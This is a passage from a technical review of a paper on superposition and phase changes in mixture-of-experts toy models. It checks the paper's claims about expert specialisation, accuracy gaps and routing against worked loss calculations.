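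This result has several possible causes. From 4 experts to 10, the expert size falls from 5 dimensions to 2 and k rises from 1 to 2. From 10 experts to 20, the size falls to 1 dimension and k rises to 5. No two models differ only in k or only in the number of experts, so the experiment can't separate these effects. The normalisation of features per dimension may also lower the curves for the two models with k above 1, if the calculation used average gate weights.

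Expert size alone could explain much of the ordering when features are very sparse. A one-dimensional expert can store two features with little interference by giving them opposite signs. A third feature has to share a sign with one of the first two, and the ReLU can't remove the positive interference between them. When one feature is active at a time and biases are zero, two features with the same sign follow the formula for the two-feature linear model, in which storing the second one never lowers the loss. So a one-dimensional expert gains little from storing more than two features. Larger experts can fit more features per dimension. In a dense model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the number of features per dimension tends to stay at 1 and then at 2 as sparsity rises, but individual features also reached dimensionalities of 2/5 and 3/8. The first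 corresponds to a pentagon, which needs two dimensions, and the second to a square antiprism, a solid with eight corners, which needs three.

A scaling argument suggests that routing should make little difference in the 4-expert model when features are extremely sparse. Nearly every non-empty input then has a single active feature, and the router sends each feature to one expert. If it divides the features evenly, each expert has 25 features for 5 dimensions, the same ratio as the dense model's 100 features for 20 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found that doubling a dense model's hidden dimensions doubles the number of features it learns, as long as there are many more features than dimensions. By that rule, each expert should pack its features about as densely as the dense model does. Any reduction in superposition would have to come from inputs with several active features or from effects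 specific to such a small space.

The rise in density that routing causes inside an expert is a possible answer, but it only favours separate dimensions if the features remain independent. In the earlier example, a feature's frequency rises from 1% of all inputs to 10% of one expert's. If two such features in the same expert were still independent, they would occur together in 1% of its inputs, but they do so in only 0.1%. When the first feature is active, the second is still active just 1% of the time. Removing inputs that contain neither feature doesn't change how often an active feature collides with the other, so the rise in density gives an expert much less reason to separate them than it first appears to. The router reduces collisions only if it sends some inputs containing one of the features elsewhere.

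The routers also differ in whether they can learn. If these experiments used reconstruction error alone, the routers in the 4-expert model and the 20-feature example get no gradient and keep their random initial weights. The routers with k = 2 and k = 5 get a gradient through the gate weights. Increasing the number of experts from 4 to 10 would then also replace a fixed router with a trained one.

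Optimisation is another possible cause. Elhage and colleagues warn that gradient descent has great difficulty with two hidden dimensions, much more than with three. To get clean results, they had to train such models several times and keep the best one. Every expert in the 10-expert model has two hidden dimensions. Chaudhari and colleagues average the loss over five runs at each sparsity level, so their results for this model may include poor solutions that better training would avoid.

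Another of their findings is evidence against reading the curves as a count of clean features. In separate experiments on router initialisation, Chaudhari and colleagues report that when all features were equally important, the experts put every feature in superposition, with high interference scores. The sweep also uses equal importance, so a low value of features per dimension can mean only that the experts store fewer features, or store them more weakly, and not that each expert keeps a few features cleanly separated.

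As of October 2026, there seems to be no published replication of this sweep and no other toy model that combines a router with synthetic features. The closest experiment is weak evidence against the sweep's result. *Do Experts Specialize?*, a Stanford student project, trained small mixture-of-experts models on images and found that each expert became less specialised as the number of experts grew. Because the true features of image data aren't known, this result doesn't directly show how much features overlap inside an expert.

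### How much accuracy do the routed models lose?

The dense model has the lowest loss at every sparsity level. Chaudhari and colleagues report that the gap is about 0.03 to 0.08 and shrinks as the number of experts grows. They attribute the dense model's advantage to its greater superposition, but they also call the gap negligible and suggest in the abstract that network sparsity may make models more interpretable "without sacrificing performance". Whether the gap is negligible depends on its unit, which is unclear because they describe it as a difference in loss but plot the logarithm of the average loss.

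The reported gap can be compared with the loss of a baseline model that stores nothing and always outputs each feature's average. The baseline's squared error per feature is the feature's variance, which is p/3 − p²/4 at density p. This is about 0.083 when features are always active, 0.031 at a density of 0.1 and 0.0033 at 0.01. The gap can't be in squared error per feature, because it would then be as large as the baseline's entire loss at a density of 0.1 and about ten times that loss at 0.01. If the gap were in squared error summed over all 100 features, it would be 1% to 3% of the baseline's loss at a density of 0.1 and 9% to 24% at 0.01.

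The reported gap seems more likely to be in the logarithm of the loss. When features are always active, a dense model with 20 dimensions can remove roughly 20% of the variance of 100 equal, independent features, leaving 80%. An expert with 5 dimensions leaves about 95%, ignoring the small amount of information in the choice among four experts. The expert's loss is therefore 1.19 times the dense model's, a difference of 0.07 in base-10 logarithms and 0.17 in natural logarithms. The absolute difference is 1.25 in summed squared error, or 0.0125 per feature. Only the base-10 value falls within the reported range. If the gap is in base-10 logarithms, the routed models' loss is 7% to 20% higher than the dense model's. This increase is modest but not negligible, and it contradicts the abstract for models with equal total dimensions.

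Part of the gap should come from the routed models having only four or five active dimensions. At a feature density of p, an input has 100p active features on average. When p is 0.1, an average of ten features must share about five dimensions, and 94% of inputs have more than five active features. That proportion falls to 38% at a density of 0.05 and to about one input in 1,900 at 0.01. So a shortage of active dimensions should matter most when features are fairly dense.

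The gap narrows with more experts even though the number of active dimensions hardly changes. A plausible reason is that smaller experts let the router choose more precisely. Suppose each of the four models stores 20 features cleanly, one per dimension. Suppose also that the router always picks the experts with the most active stored features, and that weights compensate for the averaging of outputs. At a density of 0.1, two of the 20 stored features are active on average, and the dense model recovers all of them. The table gives the average number the other models recover and the number of multiplications each model needs to score the experts and run the chosen ones. These figures follow from the model sizes and binomial probabilities and do not appear in the paper.

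| Model | k/E | Possible choices of experts | Active stored features recovered | Multiplications per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, m = 20 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 4,000 |
| 4 experts, m = 5, k = 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.2 | 1,400 |
| 10 experts, m = 2, k = 2 | 0.2 | 45 | 1.6 | 1,800 |
| 20 experts, m = 1, k = 5 | 0.25 | 15,504 | 2.0 | 3,000 |

With 4 experts, the router has to select dimensions in groups of five, and most of the dimensions it selects hold inactive features. With 20 experts, it can select features individually, and it fails only when more than five of the 20 are active, which happens on about 1% of inputs. At a density of 0.01, selecting in groups does much less harm, and the model with 4 experts recovers about 93% of the active stored features.

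However, the router offsets much of the saving in computation. With 20 experts, it computes 20 scores from 100 features, which takes 2,000 multiplications, as many as the dense model needs to compress its input. The whole model therefore uses three quarters of the dense model's multiplications, although it runs only a quarter of its own experts. As a result, the toy network with the best trade-off between loss and measured superposition also saves the least computation. In a language model, the experts are so much larger than the router that the router's computation hardly matters.

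The router also gives the larger models a way to store information outside the experts' hidden dimensions. In an extreme case with k = 1, the router might pick a certain expert only when feature 1 is active. Even with all its weights at zero, that expert could output 0.5 for feature 1 through its bias. The average squared error on those inputs would be 1/12, three quarters less than the 1/3 that results from outputting zero. None of the paper's measures of superposition would detect this feature, because they all use the weights and not the biases.

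### Dilution and duplication when several experts run

The table assumed that the weights compensate for averaging, which is harder than it sounds. If k = 2, the gates are equal, and only one of the two chosen experts stores a feature, at length 1, the layer reconstructs the feature's value x as x/2. The squared error is then x²/4, compared with x² if neither expert stored the feature.

With k = 2 and equal gates, averaging halves each expert's output, and a squared length of 2 corrects this. Storing more features this way does not increase the interference in the final output. Scaling all directions in an expert by √2 doubles both the correct signals and the interference, and averaging then halves both. With k = 5 and equal gates, the squared length has to be 5.

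But this correction requires a constant gate weight. If the expert has gate weight w and the feature has squared length a, the output is wax, so a fixed a is right for only one value of w. The best choice is a = E[w]/E[w²], where E is the average over inputs on which the feature is active, assuming that w doesn't depend on the feature's size. A share Var(w)/E[w²] of the error then remains. For example, if w is 0.4 on half of these inputs and 0.8 on the rest, the best squared length is 1.5. The output is 0.6x or 1.2x, and 10% of the error remains on average. A router can keep gate weights nearly equal by making all its scores very small, since this preserves their ranking, but the gate weights then carry no information about the input beyond which experts to run.

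Alternatively, both experts can store the feature with length 1. Each then returns x, and their weighted average is also x whatever the gate weights are, because the weights add up to one. Duplication also helps if the router sometimes leaves out one of the two experts, but it takes up space that could have gone to another feature.

Whether a place is better used for a new feature or for a second copy of one already represented depends on how important the two features are. If they are equally important, the new feature is the better choice, because representing it removes all of its error, while a second copy removes only the 10% that remained in the example. If importance falls as 0.7ⁱ, a second copy of feature 1 reduces the loss more than a first copy of feature 8. Relative to feature 1's importance, the copy of feature 1 removes 0.1 of weighted error and the copy of feature 8 removes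 0.7⁷, or about 0.08. (This comparison ignores interference and assumes that the relevant experts run whenever they are needed.) Duplicates should therefore occur mainly among the most important features, and there should be few in the 100-feature sweep, where all features are equally important.

If two experts always run together with equal gates, and store the feature with squared lengths a and b, the output is correct whenever a + b = 2. One expert can hold the whole feature, both can hold it equally, or the split can fall anywhere in between, such as three quarters and one quarter. All of these splits give the same loss on inputs where no other feature is active. The loss on those inputs therefore doesn't determine which expert "has" the feature, and two training runs could split it differently but reconstruct it equally well. An equal split works better when the gates vary, while keeping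 the feature in one expert works better when space is short.

*When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) describes a related problem in a statistical model with top-k routing. If experts make similar predictions on the inputs they share, changes in one expert can partly cancel changes in another, so data about the combined output provide less information about each expert. In the toy model too, a measurement of a single expert is most informative when k = 1 and becomes less so as more experts run together. *Research Log*, a series of forum notes on language models with very small experts, passes on a similar warning that experts that regularly activate together may share a function that tests of each expert alone would miss.

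Trained networks also show signs of overlap between experts. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) examined six mixture-of-experts architectures and found that the subspaces of different experts overlap substantially. This would happen if experts held copies of the same features, but two experts can also use the same subspace for different features. IAIFI, a research institute, reports that some features appear in more than one expert in routed sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to extract features from other networks.

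## Do the phase diagrams differ from those of the dense model?

A phase diagram for a toy model has feature sparsity on one axis and the importance of one feature, by convention the last, on the other. The colour at each point shows whether a model trained under those conditions leaves out the last feature, stores it in a direction shared with other features, or stores it in its own dimension. In the dense model, sharp borders separate these outcomes. Chaudhari and colleagues report that the sharp borders disappear when the layer has several experts, and they state in their abstract that neither feature sparsity nor importance causes discontinuous phase changes in mixture-of-experts models.

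Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" for any discontinuous change. Physicists often use the term more narrowly, for a jump that appears only as a system becomes infinitely large. A model with two features can't have that kind of jump, but its best weights can jump when the data changes slightly. The smallest dense model is simple enough for us to see where such a jump comes from.

### Why the dense model has a boundary

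A model with one hidden dimension and two features, of importance 1 and r, can store only feature 1, only feature 2, or both as an antipodal pair. Elhage and colleagues compared the exact losses of these three layouts. The formulas below are newly derived from the definitions of the data and the loss.

If the model drops feature 2 and outputs its average instead, the remaining error is the feature's variance, so the cost is

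r(p/3 − p²/4)

An antipodal pair with zero biases makes errors only when both features are active, and each feature's error is then equal to the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two uniform random numbers is 1/6, and both features are active on p² of inputs, so the cost is

p²(1 + r)/6

For r up to 1, the two costs are equal at

p = 4r/(2 + 5r)

This is 4/7 when the features are equally important, or a sparsity of about 0.43. Below that density the pair is cheaper, and above it dropping a feature is cheaper. If r is 0.1, the crossing moves down to p = 0.16, because an unimportant feature is worth storing only if it rarely disturbs the important one. (For r above 1, the model drops feature 1 instead, and the crossing is at 4/(5 + 2r).)

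A crossing like this makes a sharp boundary because the best loss follows whichever curve is lower. The curves meet at the crossing, so the best loss is continuous, but its slope jumps. Physicists call this a first-order change. With r = 1, the slope with respect to density falls from about 0.38 to 0.05. The best weights change from [1, −1] to [1, 0], so the squared length of feature 2 jumps from 1 to 0.

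These formulas place the boundary only roughly, because they compare fixed layouts and a trained model can adjust its weights and biases. Suppose the features are equally important (r = 1) and the pair has squared lengths of 1/2 and biases of p/2. Before the ReLU, the pair's loss equals the loss from dropping a feature. The ReLU raises some negative outputs to zero, which can only bring them closer to the true values, so this weaker pair has a lower loss than dropping a feature at every density below 1. Biases also strongly affect the loss from dropping a feature. *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization*, a blog post that redoes the two-feature diagram, leaves biases out of the model. The loss from dropping feature 2 is then rp/3, and the crossing moves to p = 2r/(1 + r).

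The boundary shifts again if r scales the last feature's value, as it does in the experiments of Chaudhari and colleagues. For r up to 1, the same calculation gives a crossing at p = 4/(11 − 4r). Over their range of r, from 0.1 to 3, the predicted boundary stays between sparsities of 0.43 and 0.62. If r were an importance weight instead, the boundary would reach a sparsity of 0.84 at r = 0.1. Their phase diagrams for the dense model should therefore look different from those of 2022.

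### Two experts with one feature each

Now add a second expert with one hidden dimension, and run one expert per input. Let each expert keep one feature, and let the router choose the expert whose feature has the larger value. This layout makes half the error of the antipodal pair, because it loses only the smaller feature and leaves the larger one intact. With zero biases, the cost is

p²(1 + r)/12

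In the last column of the table, the router is the same, but each expert can output a fitted constant for the feature it lacks. All values are for r = 1.

| Density p | Drop one feature | Antipodal pair, zero biases | One feature per expert, zero biases | One feature per expert, fitted biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 | 0.0017 | 0.0016 |
| 0.5 | 0.1042 | 0.0833 | 0.0417 | 0.0343 |
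| 0.9 | 0.0975 | 0.2700 | 0.1350 | 0.0621 |
| 1.0 | 0.0833 | 0.3333 | 0.1667 | 0.0556 |

With zero biases, the routed layout always does better than the pair, but above a density of 0.8 it does worse than dropping a feature. Fitted biases fix this at r = 1. For other values of r, the router may also have to favour one expert.

The routed layout beats dropping feature 2 for any r and any density strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the first expert has the same weights and biases as the dense model that drops feature 2, the second expert stores feature 2, and the router chooses the second expert only when feature 2 is active and feature 1 is not. On those inputs, which are p(1 − p) of the total, the routed model is exactly right and the dense model almost never is. On all other inputs the two models give the same output. A linear router can get as close to this rule as needed by scoring the experts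 x₁ and tx₂, with t small enough. The same argument with the features swapped covers dropping feature 1.

So the layout with one feature per expert, at its best settings, has a lower loss than both dense candidates at every density between 0 and 1. The dense boundary marked the point where one candidate overtook the other, and it disappears because neither is now the best choice anywhere. The share of inputs that goes to each expert can still change as r falls. With zero biases, the best rule is to choose the first expert when x₁ is larger than √r·x₂, and this threshold changes smoothly with r.

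### What the trained models did

Chaudhari and colleagues trained models in three sizes, always with one active expert per input, at sparsities from 0.1 to 1.

| Features | Dimensions per expert | Total dimensions with 1 expert | With 2 experts | With 3 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | not trained |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

They trained ten models for each point in the phase diagram and kept the one with the lowest loss. Elhage and colleagues also trained ten per point, but threw out the worst and averaged the rest. Each expert has its own diagram, where color shows the last feature's squared length in that expert and its interference score. White means the expert doesn't represent the feature, blue to purple means it represents the feature with little interference, and red means the feature is in superposition.

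All three single-expert models had a clear phase change, which confirms the 2022 result. In the two-expert models, one expert usually looked like a softer version of the dense model, while the other stored the last feature with much less interference. Chaudhari and colleagues describe one expert in each case as specialising in the most important feature.

The differences depend on the number of features and the dimension of the experts. With two features, the dense model ignored the last feature when features were frequently active, while the routed model mostly kept it. With three features and two-dimensional experts, the dense model's phase diagram had a white region at low to middling sparsity where the last feature was relatively unimportant. Each added expert increased the last feature's length and helped fill in this region. With three features and one-dimensional experts, the last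 feature's length didn't grow in this way, because the experts already stored the other two features in superposition and had no space for a third in the same dimension.

At sparsities from roughly 0.48 to 0.7, the diagrams for two experts and three features also showed a patchwork of ignored, shared and separately stored features. It appeared in one expert of the one-dimensional model and in both experts of the two-dimensional model. Chaudhari and colleagues saw no such patchwork in dense models. They suggest that several representations have similar losses in this region, so training doesn't consistently settle on one.

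### How much of the change comes from extra dimensions?

These experiments match the models on active dimensions, so each added expert gives the mixture-of-experts model more total dimensions. With two features and two one-dimensional experts, it has one dimension per feature. A dense model with two dimensions would have no boundary either, because it could store both features perfectly at any sparsity. So the loss of the boundary in this case doesn't show that routing changes how a network represents features when it has too few dimensions for them.

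Only one of the routed models, the one with three features and two one-dimensional experts, has fewer total dimensions than features. A crossing should remain there. The model can store two features in one expert and the third in the other, which causes errors only when two or more features are active and gives a loss of order p². Or it can store one feature per expert and drop the third, which gives a loss of order p. The first option must therefore have the lower loss when features are sparse enough.

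We can estimate where this crossing occurs for r = 1. Suppose the sharing layout sends an input to the expert with the pair when x₁ + x₂ exceeds x₃. With zero biases, the average loss over all combinations of active features is 2p²/3 − 0.075p³. Dropping the third feature, with its average as the output, gives a loss of p/3 − p²/12. The two are equal at p ≈ 0.47, or a sparsity of about 0.53. This is inside the region where Chaudhari and colleagues found the patchwork, and they describe the diagram there as "mostly discrete but mixed". Their results therefore contain an exception to the claim in the abstract.

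The same model can also be compared with a dense model that has equal total dimensions, the one with three features and two dimensions. Chaudhari and colleagues mention a parameter match between the two but don't use it to test the claim. At r = 1, the simple formulas predict a boundary for both, at a sparsity of 0.43 for the dense model and 0.53 for the routed one. The dense model should also have the lower loss in the sparse region. At a density of 0.1, the loss of its best simple layout is 0.0033, compared with 0.0066 for the routed model. This one small case suggests that when storage is equally scarce, routing moves the boundary but does not remove it. A stronger test would use more features than total dimensions throughout, for example six features with three one-dimensional experts against a dense model with three dimensions.

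Dense models can also have gradual transitions. In the one studied by Scherlis and colleagues, the boundary is sharp only when features are fairly dense. With six features, three dimensions and a density of 0.1, their formulas give a capacity for the last feature that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as its importance goes from about 0.18 to 2.1 times that of the others. A smooth colour change in a routed model could be an effect of routing, but showing this would require checking that the same change is sharp in a dense model with the same task and total storage.

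### Near-ties in the two-dimensional experts

The other model has three features and two experts with two dimensions each. Its four dimensions are enough to give every feature its own, so a shortage of total dimensions can't explain the patchwork. But the router can use only two dimensions on any input, and this makes sharing them worthwhile again.

The following calculations, which are not in the paper, compare three layouts with equally important features and zero biases. In the first, one expert stores features 1 and 2, the other stores 1 and 3, and no features share a dimension. When features 2 and 3 are both active, the model has to drop one of them, which adds p²/6 to the expected loss.

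In the second layout, one expert again stores features 1 and 2 separately. The other gives feature 3 its own dimension and stores features 1 and 2 as an antipodal pair in its other dimension. For any two active features, at least one expert can now reconstruct both perfectly. For example, if features 1 and 3 are active, the second expert reconstructs both, because feature 2, which shares a dimension with feature 1, is inactive. With a suitable router, nearly all of the error comes from inputs with all three features active.

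In the third layout, the first expert stores feature 1 alone and pairs 2 with 3, while the second stores feature 3 alone and pairs 1 with 2. A router that compares x₁ with x₃ always picks the better expert, and the loss is p³/5. The table gives the loss of each layout. The second layout's loss is for the router threshold that minimises it.

| Sparsity | No sharing | Pair in one expert | Pair in both experts |
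|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0417 | 0.0229 | 0.0250 |
| 0.7 | 0.0150 | 0.0055 | 0.0054 |
| 0.9 | 0.0017 | 0.00025 | 0.00020 |

Storing every feature separately is the worst choice in all three rows, even though the model has a spare dimension. This counts against the idea that experts tend to store features separately once they have enough dimensions. At higher densities the comparison can reverse, especially with fitted biases.

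The two layouts with pairs are within about 10% of each other at sparsities from 0.5 to 0.8, and they differ in a way the diagrams would show. Since the features are equally important, any of them can take any role. In the second layout, the last feature can be absent from an expert, alone in a dimension, or half of a pair. Small chance differences in training could therefore produce different arrangements at neighbouring points on the diagram. This fits Chaudhari and colleagues' explanation for the patchwork, and the sparsity range is close to theirs. The match may be partly luck, because the calculation ignores biases and covers only r = 1.

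The calculation also fits their report of the patchwork for two experts but not for three. With three two-dimensional experts, each pair of features can have its own expert. The model then drops only the smallest feature when all three features are active, which gives a loss of p³/10. This is half the loss of the layout with a pair in both experts, so clean storage becomes the best of the options considered here by a wide margin.

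Scherlis and colleagues found a more extreme tie in their dense model. Where the sharp part of the boundary ends, every way of dividing the capacity gives the same loss as long as the model uses all of it, so a feature could be ignored, shared or separate. A patchwork therefore does not by itself show that experts follow a different strategy from dense models.

### Swapped labels and failed runs

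A similar patchwork could have two less interesting causes. The first is that the numbering of experts is arbitrary. In the two-feature model, storing feature 1 in expert 1 and feature 2 in expert 2 is the same solution as the reverse. If one training run finds the first version and the next finds the second, the last feature will seem to move from one expert to the other, although the two models are equivalent. A diagram that tracks one expert number across hundreds of separately trained models could show these swaps as speckles.

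Statisticians know this problem from mixture models, which describe data as coming from several overlapping groups. Green (2017), in *Introduction to finite mixtures*, calls the group labels "artificial creatures of the choice of representation". In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) prove that reordering the experts and the router's rows together leaves the network's output unchanged, except on inputs where scores tie. They also prove that, under certain conditions and with more than one active expert, the router's only other symmetry is adding the same amount to every score.

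Chaudhari and colleagues don't describe any step for matching experts between neighbouring points, but label swaps alone don't explain their diagrams well. Random swaps should produce speckles wherever the two experts differ, yet the speckles appear only between sparsities of 0.48 and 0.7. Outside this range the experts seem to remain distinct, so something may keep their labels fixed. Reusing the same random seeds could do this, as could a tie-breaking rule like the one Tran and colleagues use, which picks the lower-numbered expert. With three features at a sparsity of 0.6, about 22% of inputs are empty, and such a rule would send all of them to the first expert.

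The other explanation is that training sometimes fails to find the best solution. Chaudhari and colleagues found that adding experts lowers the average loss but also makes it vary more from point to point, especially when there are as many experts as features. They attribute this variation to unstable training. In a separate example with two features and three one-dimensional experts, three models that differed only in their starting routers ended with losses of 0.08, 0.04 and 0.025. Keeping the best of ten runs helps, but only if good runs are fairly common. If each run has a 20% chance of reaching the best layout, all ten miss it about 11% of the time, and if the chance is 10%, they all miss it about 35% of the time.

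The load-balancing penalty may also affect which solution the model learns. With two experts, the penalty ranges from about 0.01 to 0.02. At a density of 0.1, splitting two equally important features between the experts reduces reconstruction error by less than 0.002 compared with an antipodal pair. If the code adds the two losses as written in the paper, the penalty could matter more than reconstruction error in the sparse part of the diagram.

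Even dense models can give messy diagrams when training is imperfect. *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* compares an exact diagram for two features with one from trained networks, and the trained one is noisy despite the author's efforts to clean it up. Chaudhari and colleagues saw no patchwork in their own dense models, which is evidence against a general failure of training. But training could still fail specifically in routed models, where it has to find a good router as well as good weights.

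The most useful control is to relabel the experts before drawing the diagrams. If swapped labels cause the patchwork, it should then disappear. With at most three experts, one can try every ordering (six at most) at each point and keep the one whose weights best match those of a neighbouring point. Tran and colleagues developed a weight-matching method for larger models and used it to show that independently trained networks often lie in the same low-loss region once their experts are in corresponding order.

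If it remains, the losses of all ten runs at each point would help separate the other two explanations. If near-ties are the cause, the runs should have different layouts but almost equal losses. If failed training is the cause, the odd-looking points should have higher losses than their neighbours, and more runs should clean them up. One could also start training from each layout in the last table and follow its loss as sparsity changes. Elhage and colleagues did something similar with five features in two dimensions. They used the failed runs to trace the losses of a pentagon and of two antipodal pairs, and saw the curves cross. If the curves for two routed layouts cross in the same way, the routed model has a first-order phase change there, even if its diagram looks blurred.

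## What decides which features an expert holds?

Any expert in the routed toy model can store any feature. Chaudhari and colleagues varied the router's starting weights and found that experts cleanly store the important features that the router initially sent them. A possible reason, based on the model's equations, is that a router with only one active expert may never learn anything.

### Which inputs reach an expert

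With k = 1, the router picks the expert with the highest score. If wₑ is the row of the router matrix that belongs to expert e, this expert receives the input x when

(wₑ − wⱼ) · x > 0 for every other expert j

Each of these conditions splits the input space in two along a flat boundary through the origin, so the inputs that meet all of them form a convex cone. If two inputs are in the cone, then so is every point on the line segment between them, and so is every positive multiple of either one.

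An input with a single active feature therefore goes to the same expert however strong the feature is, and Chaudhari and colleagues say that this expert "occupies" the feature. When only feature i is active, each expert's score is its weight for feature i times the feature's value, so the expert with the largest weight in column i of the router matrix occupies the feature. Because the cone is convex, an expert that occupies several features also receives every input in which only those features are active.

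When different experts occupy the active features, which expert scores highest depends on the features' sizes, and it can be one that occupies none of them. Suppose three experts have the scores x₁, x₂ and 0.7(x₁ + x₂). The first occupies feature 1, the second feature 2, and the third neither, but the third has the highest score, 1.4, when x₁ = x₂ = 1.

This picture does not hold when k is larger than 1. With k = 2, each pair of experts has a convex cone, but a single expert's region is the union of the cones of all its pairs, which need not be convex. For example, suppose the scores are 3x₁, 3x₂ and x₁ + x₂. The third expert runs when either feature is active alone. At (1, 1) the scores are 3, 3 and 2, so it doesn't run, even though it occupies both features. The gate weights also change with the feature's strength. Scores of 1 and 0 give gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and doubling the input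 changes these to 0.88 and 0.12. Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge that occupancy may not make sense beyond k = 1. Limiting it to k = 1 excludes two of the three routed models in their main comparison of superposition.

### Specialisation as occupying and storing

Chaudhari and colleagues object to judging specialisation by load balancing, because an even spread of inputs doesn't show that each expert runs when its own concepts are present. They propose calling an expert specialised if it occupies certain features and represents them "relatively monosemantically". The features don't need a common theme, and those in the toy data can't have one because they are independent. *RouterInterp* takes a similar view of language models, describing experts as specialising in a collection of separate fine-grained features rather than one broad domain.

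Their smallest example has two features and three one-dimensional experts. It consists of the three training runs mentioned earlier, which differed only in their starting routers:

- In the run with a loss of 0.08, one expert receives every input.
- In the run with a loss of 0.04, a second expert receives a small share of the inputs, in which feature 1 is active.
- In the run with a loss of 0.025, one expert runs when only feature 1 is active, another when only feature 2 is active, and the third when both are.

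Chaudhari and colleagues report the same tendency in two-feature models with two to seven experts, where the loss is usually lower when more experts share the input space.

Simple layouts have losses of about this size if each feature is active half the time. In the earlier calculations for that density, an antipodal pair costs 0.083 and one feature per expert costs 0.042. Adding a third expert for the inputs with two active features brings the loss down to 0.021, because this expert can store one feature and output the other's average through its bias, which halves the error on those inputs. (These figures are not in the paper, and its caption for the example gives no density.)

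The third expert doesn't count as specialised under the proposed definition. It occupies neither feature, since each feature is routed to another expert when it is active alone. Yet the third expert does specialise in a combination of features, and the best of the three models depends on this expert.

### Assigning features before training

Chaudhari and colleagues then tested whether the starting router determines what the experts store. They used 20 features and four experts with five dimensions each, running one expert per input. Importance again fell exponentially from feature to feature. They set the router's initial weights in three ways:

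| Starting router | Features that each expert occupies at first | Features stored monosemantically |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | One | That feature and no other |
| Ordered k-hot | Five, in order of importance | Four of the top five, in the first expert; none of the assigned features in the others |
| Random k-hot | Five, drawn at random | Only the most important of the assigned features, in each expert |

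The k in "k-hot" is the number of features assigned to an expert and is unrelated to top-k routing. In the ordered version, the other three experts didn't store the five most important features cleanly either.

Making all features equally important put them all in superposition. Even then, the features that an expert occupied at the start had interference scores that were on average 1.03 standard deviations lower than the rest. The starting router therefore had a real effect, but the word "relatively" makes the definition easy to meet, because a feature can have much less interference than the others and still overlap heavily with them.

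Routing affects storage because it changes each expert's training data. For a given router with k = 1, the loss splits into one separate sum per expert:

L = Σₑ Σ (over x in the cone of e) Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢᵉ)²

Each expert is therefore a dense toy model trained on the inputs in its own cone. If the router stays fixed, the routed model is exactly an aggregation of dense models, each trained on different data. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that it is misleading to think of a mixture of experts as an aggregation of dense models, which is right if the dense models are all trained on the same data.

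The caption for these experiments gives the feature sparsity as S = 0.1, which would mean features are active 90% of the time. A dense model hardly uses superposition at that sparsity, so clean storage in the experts would not be evidence of any special effect of routing. The paper's earlier 20-feature examples use a density of 0.1, so the caption may have mislabeled density as sparsity.

The results suggest a density of 0.1. If the router keeps its starting weights, the second expert in the ordered k-hot experiment receives an input when features 6 to 10 have a larger sum than any other group of five. At a density of 0.1, each of these features is active on about 27% of the non-empty inputs that reach the expert, and any other feature on about 6%. Dropping a feature adds its variance times its importance to the loss. By this calculation, features 6 to 10 have between six and seven times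 the variance of features 1 to 5 among the expert's inputs, but only about a sixth of the importance. These differences nearly cancel, so the expert has ten sparse features of similar value and only five dimensions for them. This favours superposition, and Chaudhari and colleagues found that the expert stored neither group cleanly. In the first expert, the most important features are also the most frequent, which favours giving them their own dimensions.

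At a density of 0.9 the outcome should be quite different, with each of the four experts cleanly storing features 1 to 5, but the reported results contradict this. The reason for the prediction is that all the groups have similar sums most of the time at that density, so choosing the largest changes the variance of any feature by only about 10%. Each expert would then face nearly the same problem as a dense model with five dimensions.

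The diagonal experiment is also consistent with a density of 0.1. An expert is selected without a tie only when its own feature is active and larger than the other three assigned features. Apart from ties, a feature that is active on 10% of all inputs is therefore active on every input its expert receives, which favours giving it its own dimension.

### Can the router learn at all?

So far the calculations have assumed that the router keeps its starting weights. As noted earlier, the published equations imply that it does when k = 1, unless the loss includes a balancing penalty. The derivative of the output with respect to the score of a chosen expert a shows why:

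∂x′/∂sₐ = wₐ (x′ᵃ − x′)

Raising an expert's score moves the combined output towards that expert's own output. When k = 1, the combined output is already that expert's output, so the derivative is zero and the reconstruction error gives the router no gradient.

Earlier designs avoided this problem. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) applied the softmax only to the k scores they kept, and noted that the gate weights have nonzero derivatives if k > 1. *Improving Routing in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Graph of Tokens* (2025) proves that this gives the same gate weights as taking the softmax over all experts and then rescaling the chosen ones, as the toy model does. The condition k > 1 therefore applies to the toy model too.

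Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, used a single expert per token but did not rescale its gate weight. If the softmax gives the chosen expert a probability of 0.67, the layer multiplies the expert's output by 0.67. A higher score makes the output larger, so the router gets a gradient. This signal is indirect because it depends on whether a larger output from this expert would help. It does not compare that output with what another expert would have produced, but it was enough for them to train large language models. *BRANCH-MoE* (2026) warns that rescaling with a single expert discards the router's only measure of confidence in its choice.

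A load-balancing penalty can change how the toy router assigns inputs, but it lowers the scores of busy experts regardless of which features they store. It can help an expert that receives no inputs start receiving some, but it provides no information about how well each expert reconstructs a given feature.

If the code follows the equations, the initial routing largely determines which features each expert stores, because the router divides up the inputs before training starts and each expert then adapts to its share. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that experts "naturally organize around coherent features when initialization encourages this specialization", but in that case most of the organisation comes from the initialisation. This would also explain why three runs of the two-feature example ended so differently. If all the router's weights are independent draws from the same symmetric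 distribution, a router for three experts sends every input to one expert with probability 1/3, the chance that the same expert has the largest weight for both features. It uses exactly two experts with probability 7/12 and all three with probability 1/12. These two probabilities can be found by plotting each expert's two weights as a point. The number of experts in use is one plus the number of sides of the resulting triangle that face up and to the right, and that number of sides averages 3/4. Without a useful gradient, a run that starts by sending every input to one expert continues to do so.

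This is an inference from the text and has not yet been checked against the published code. A single line that skipped the rescaling when k = 1 would give the router a gradient. The simplest check is to compare the router's weights before and after training. The answer also affects how far the toy model can represent larger networks. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) reports a geometric coupling between routers and their experts in those networks.

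### A hundred features and ten experts

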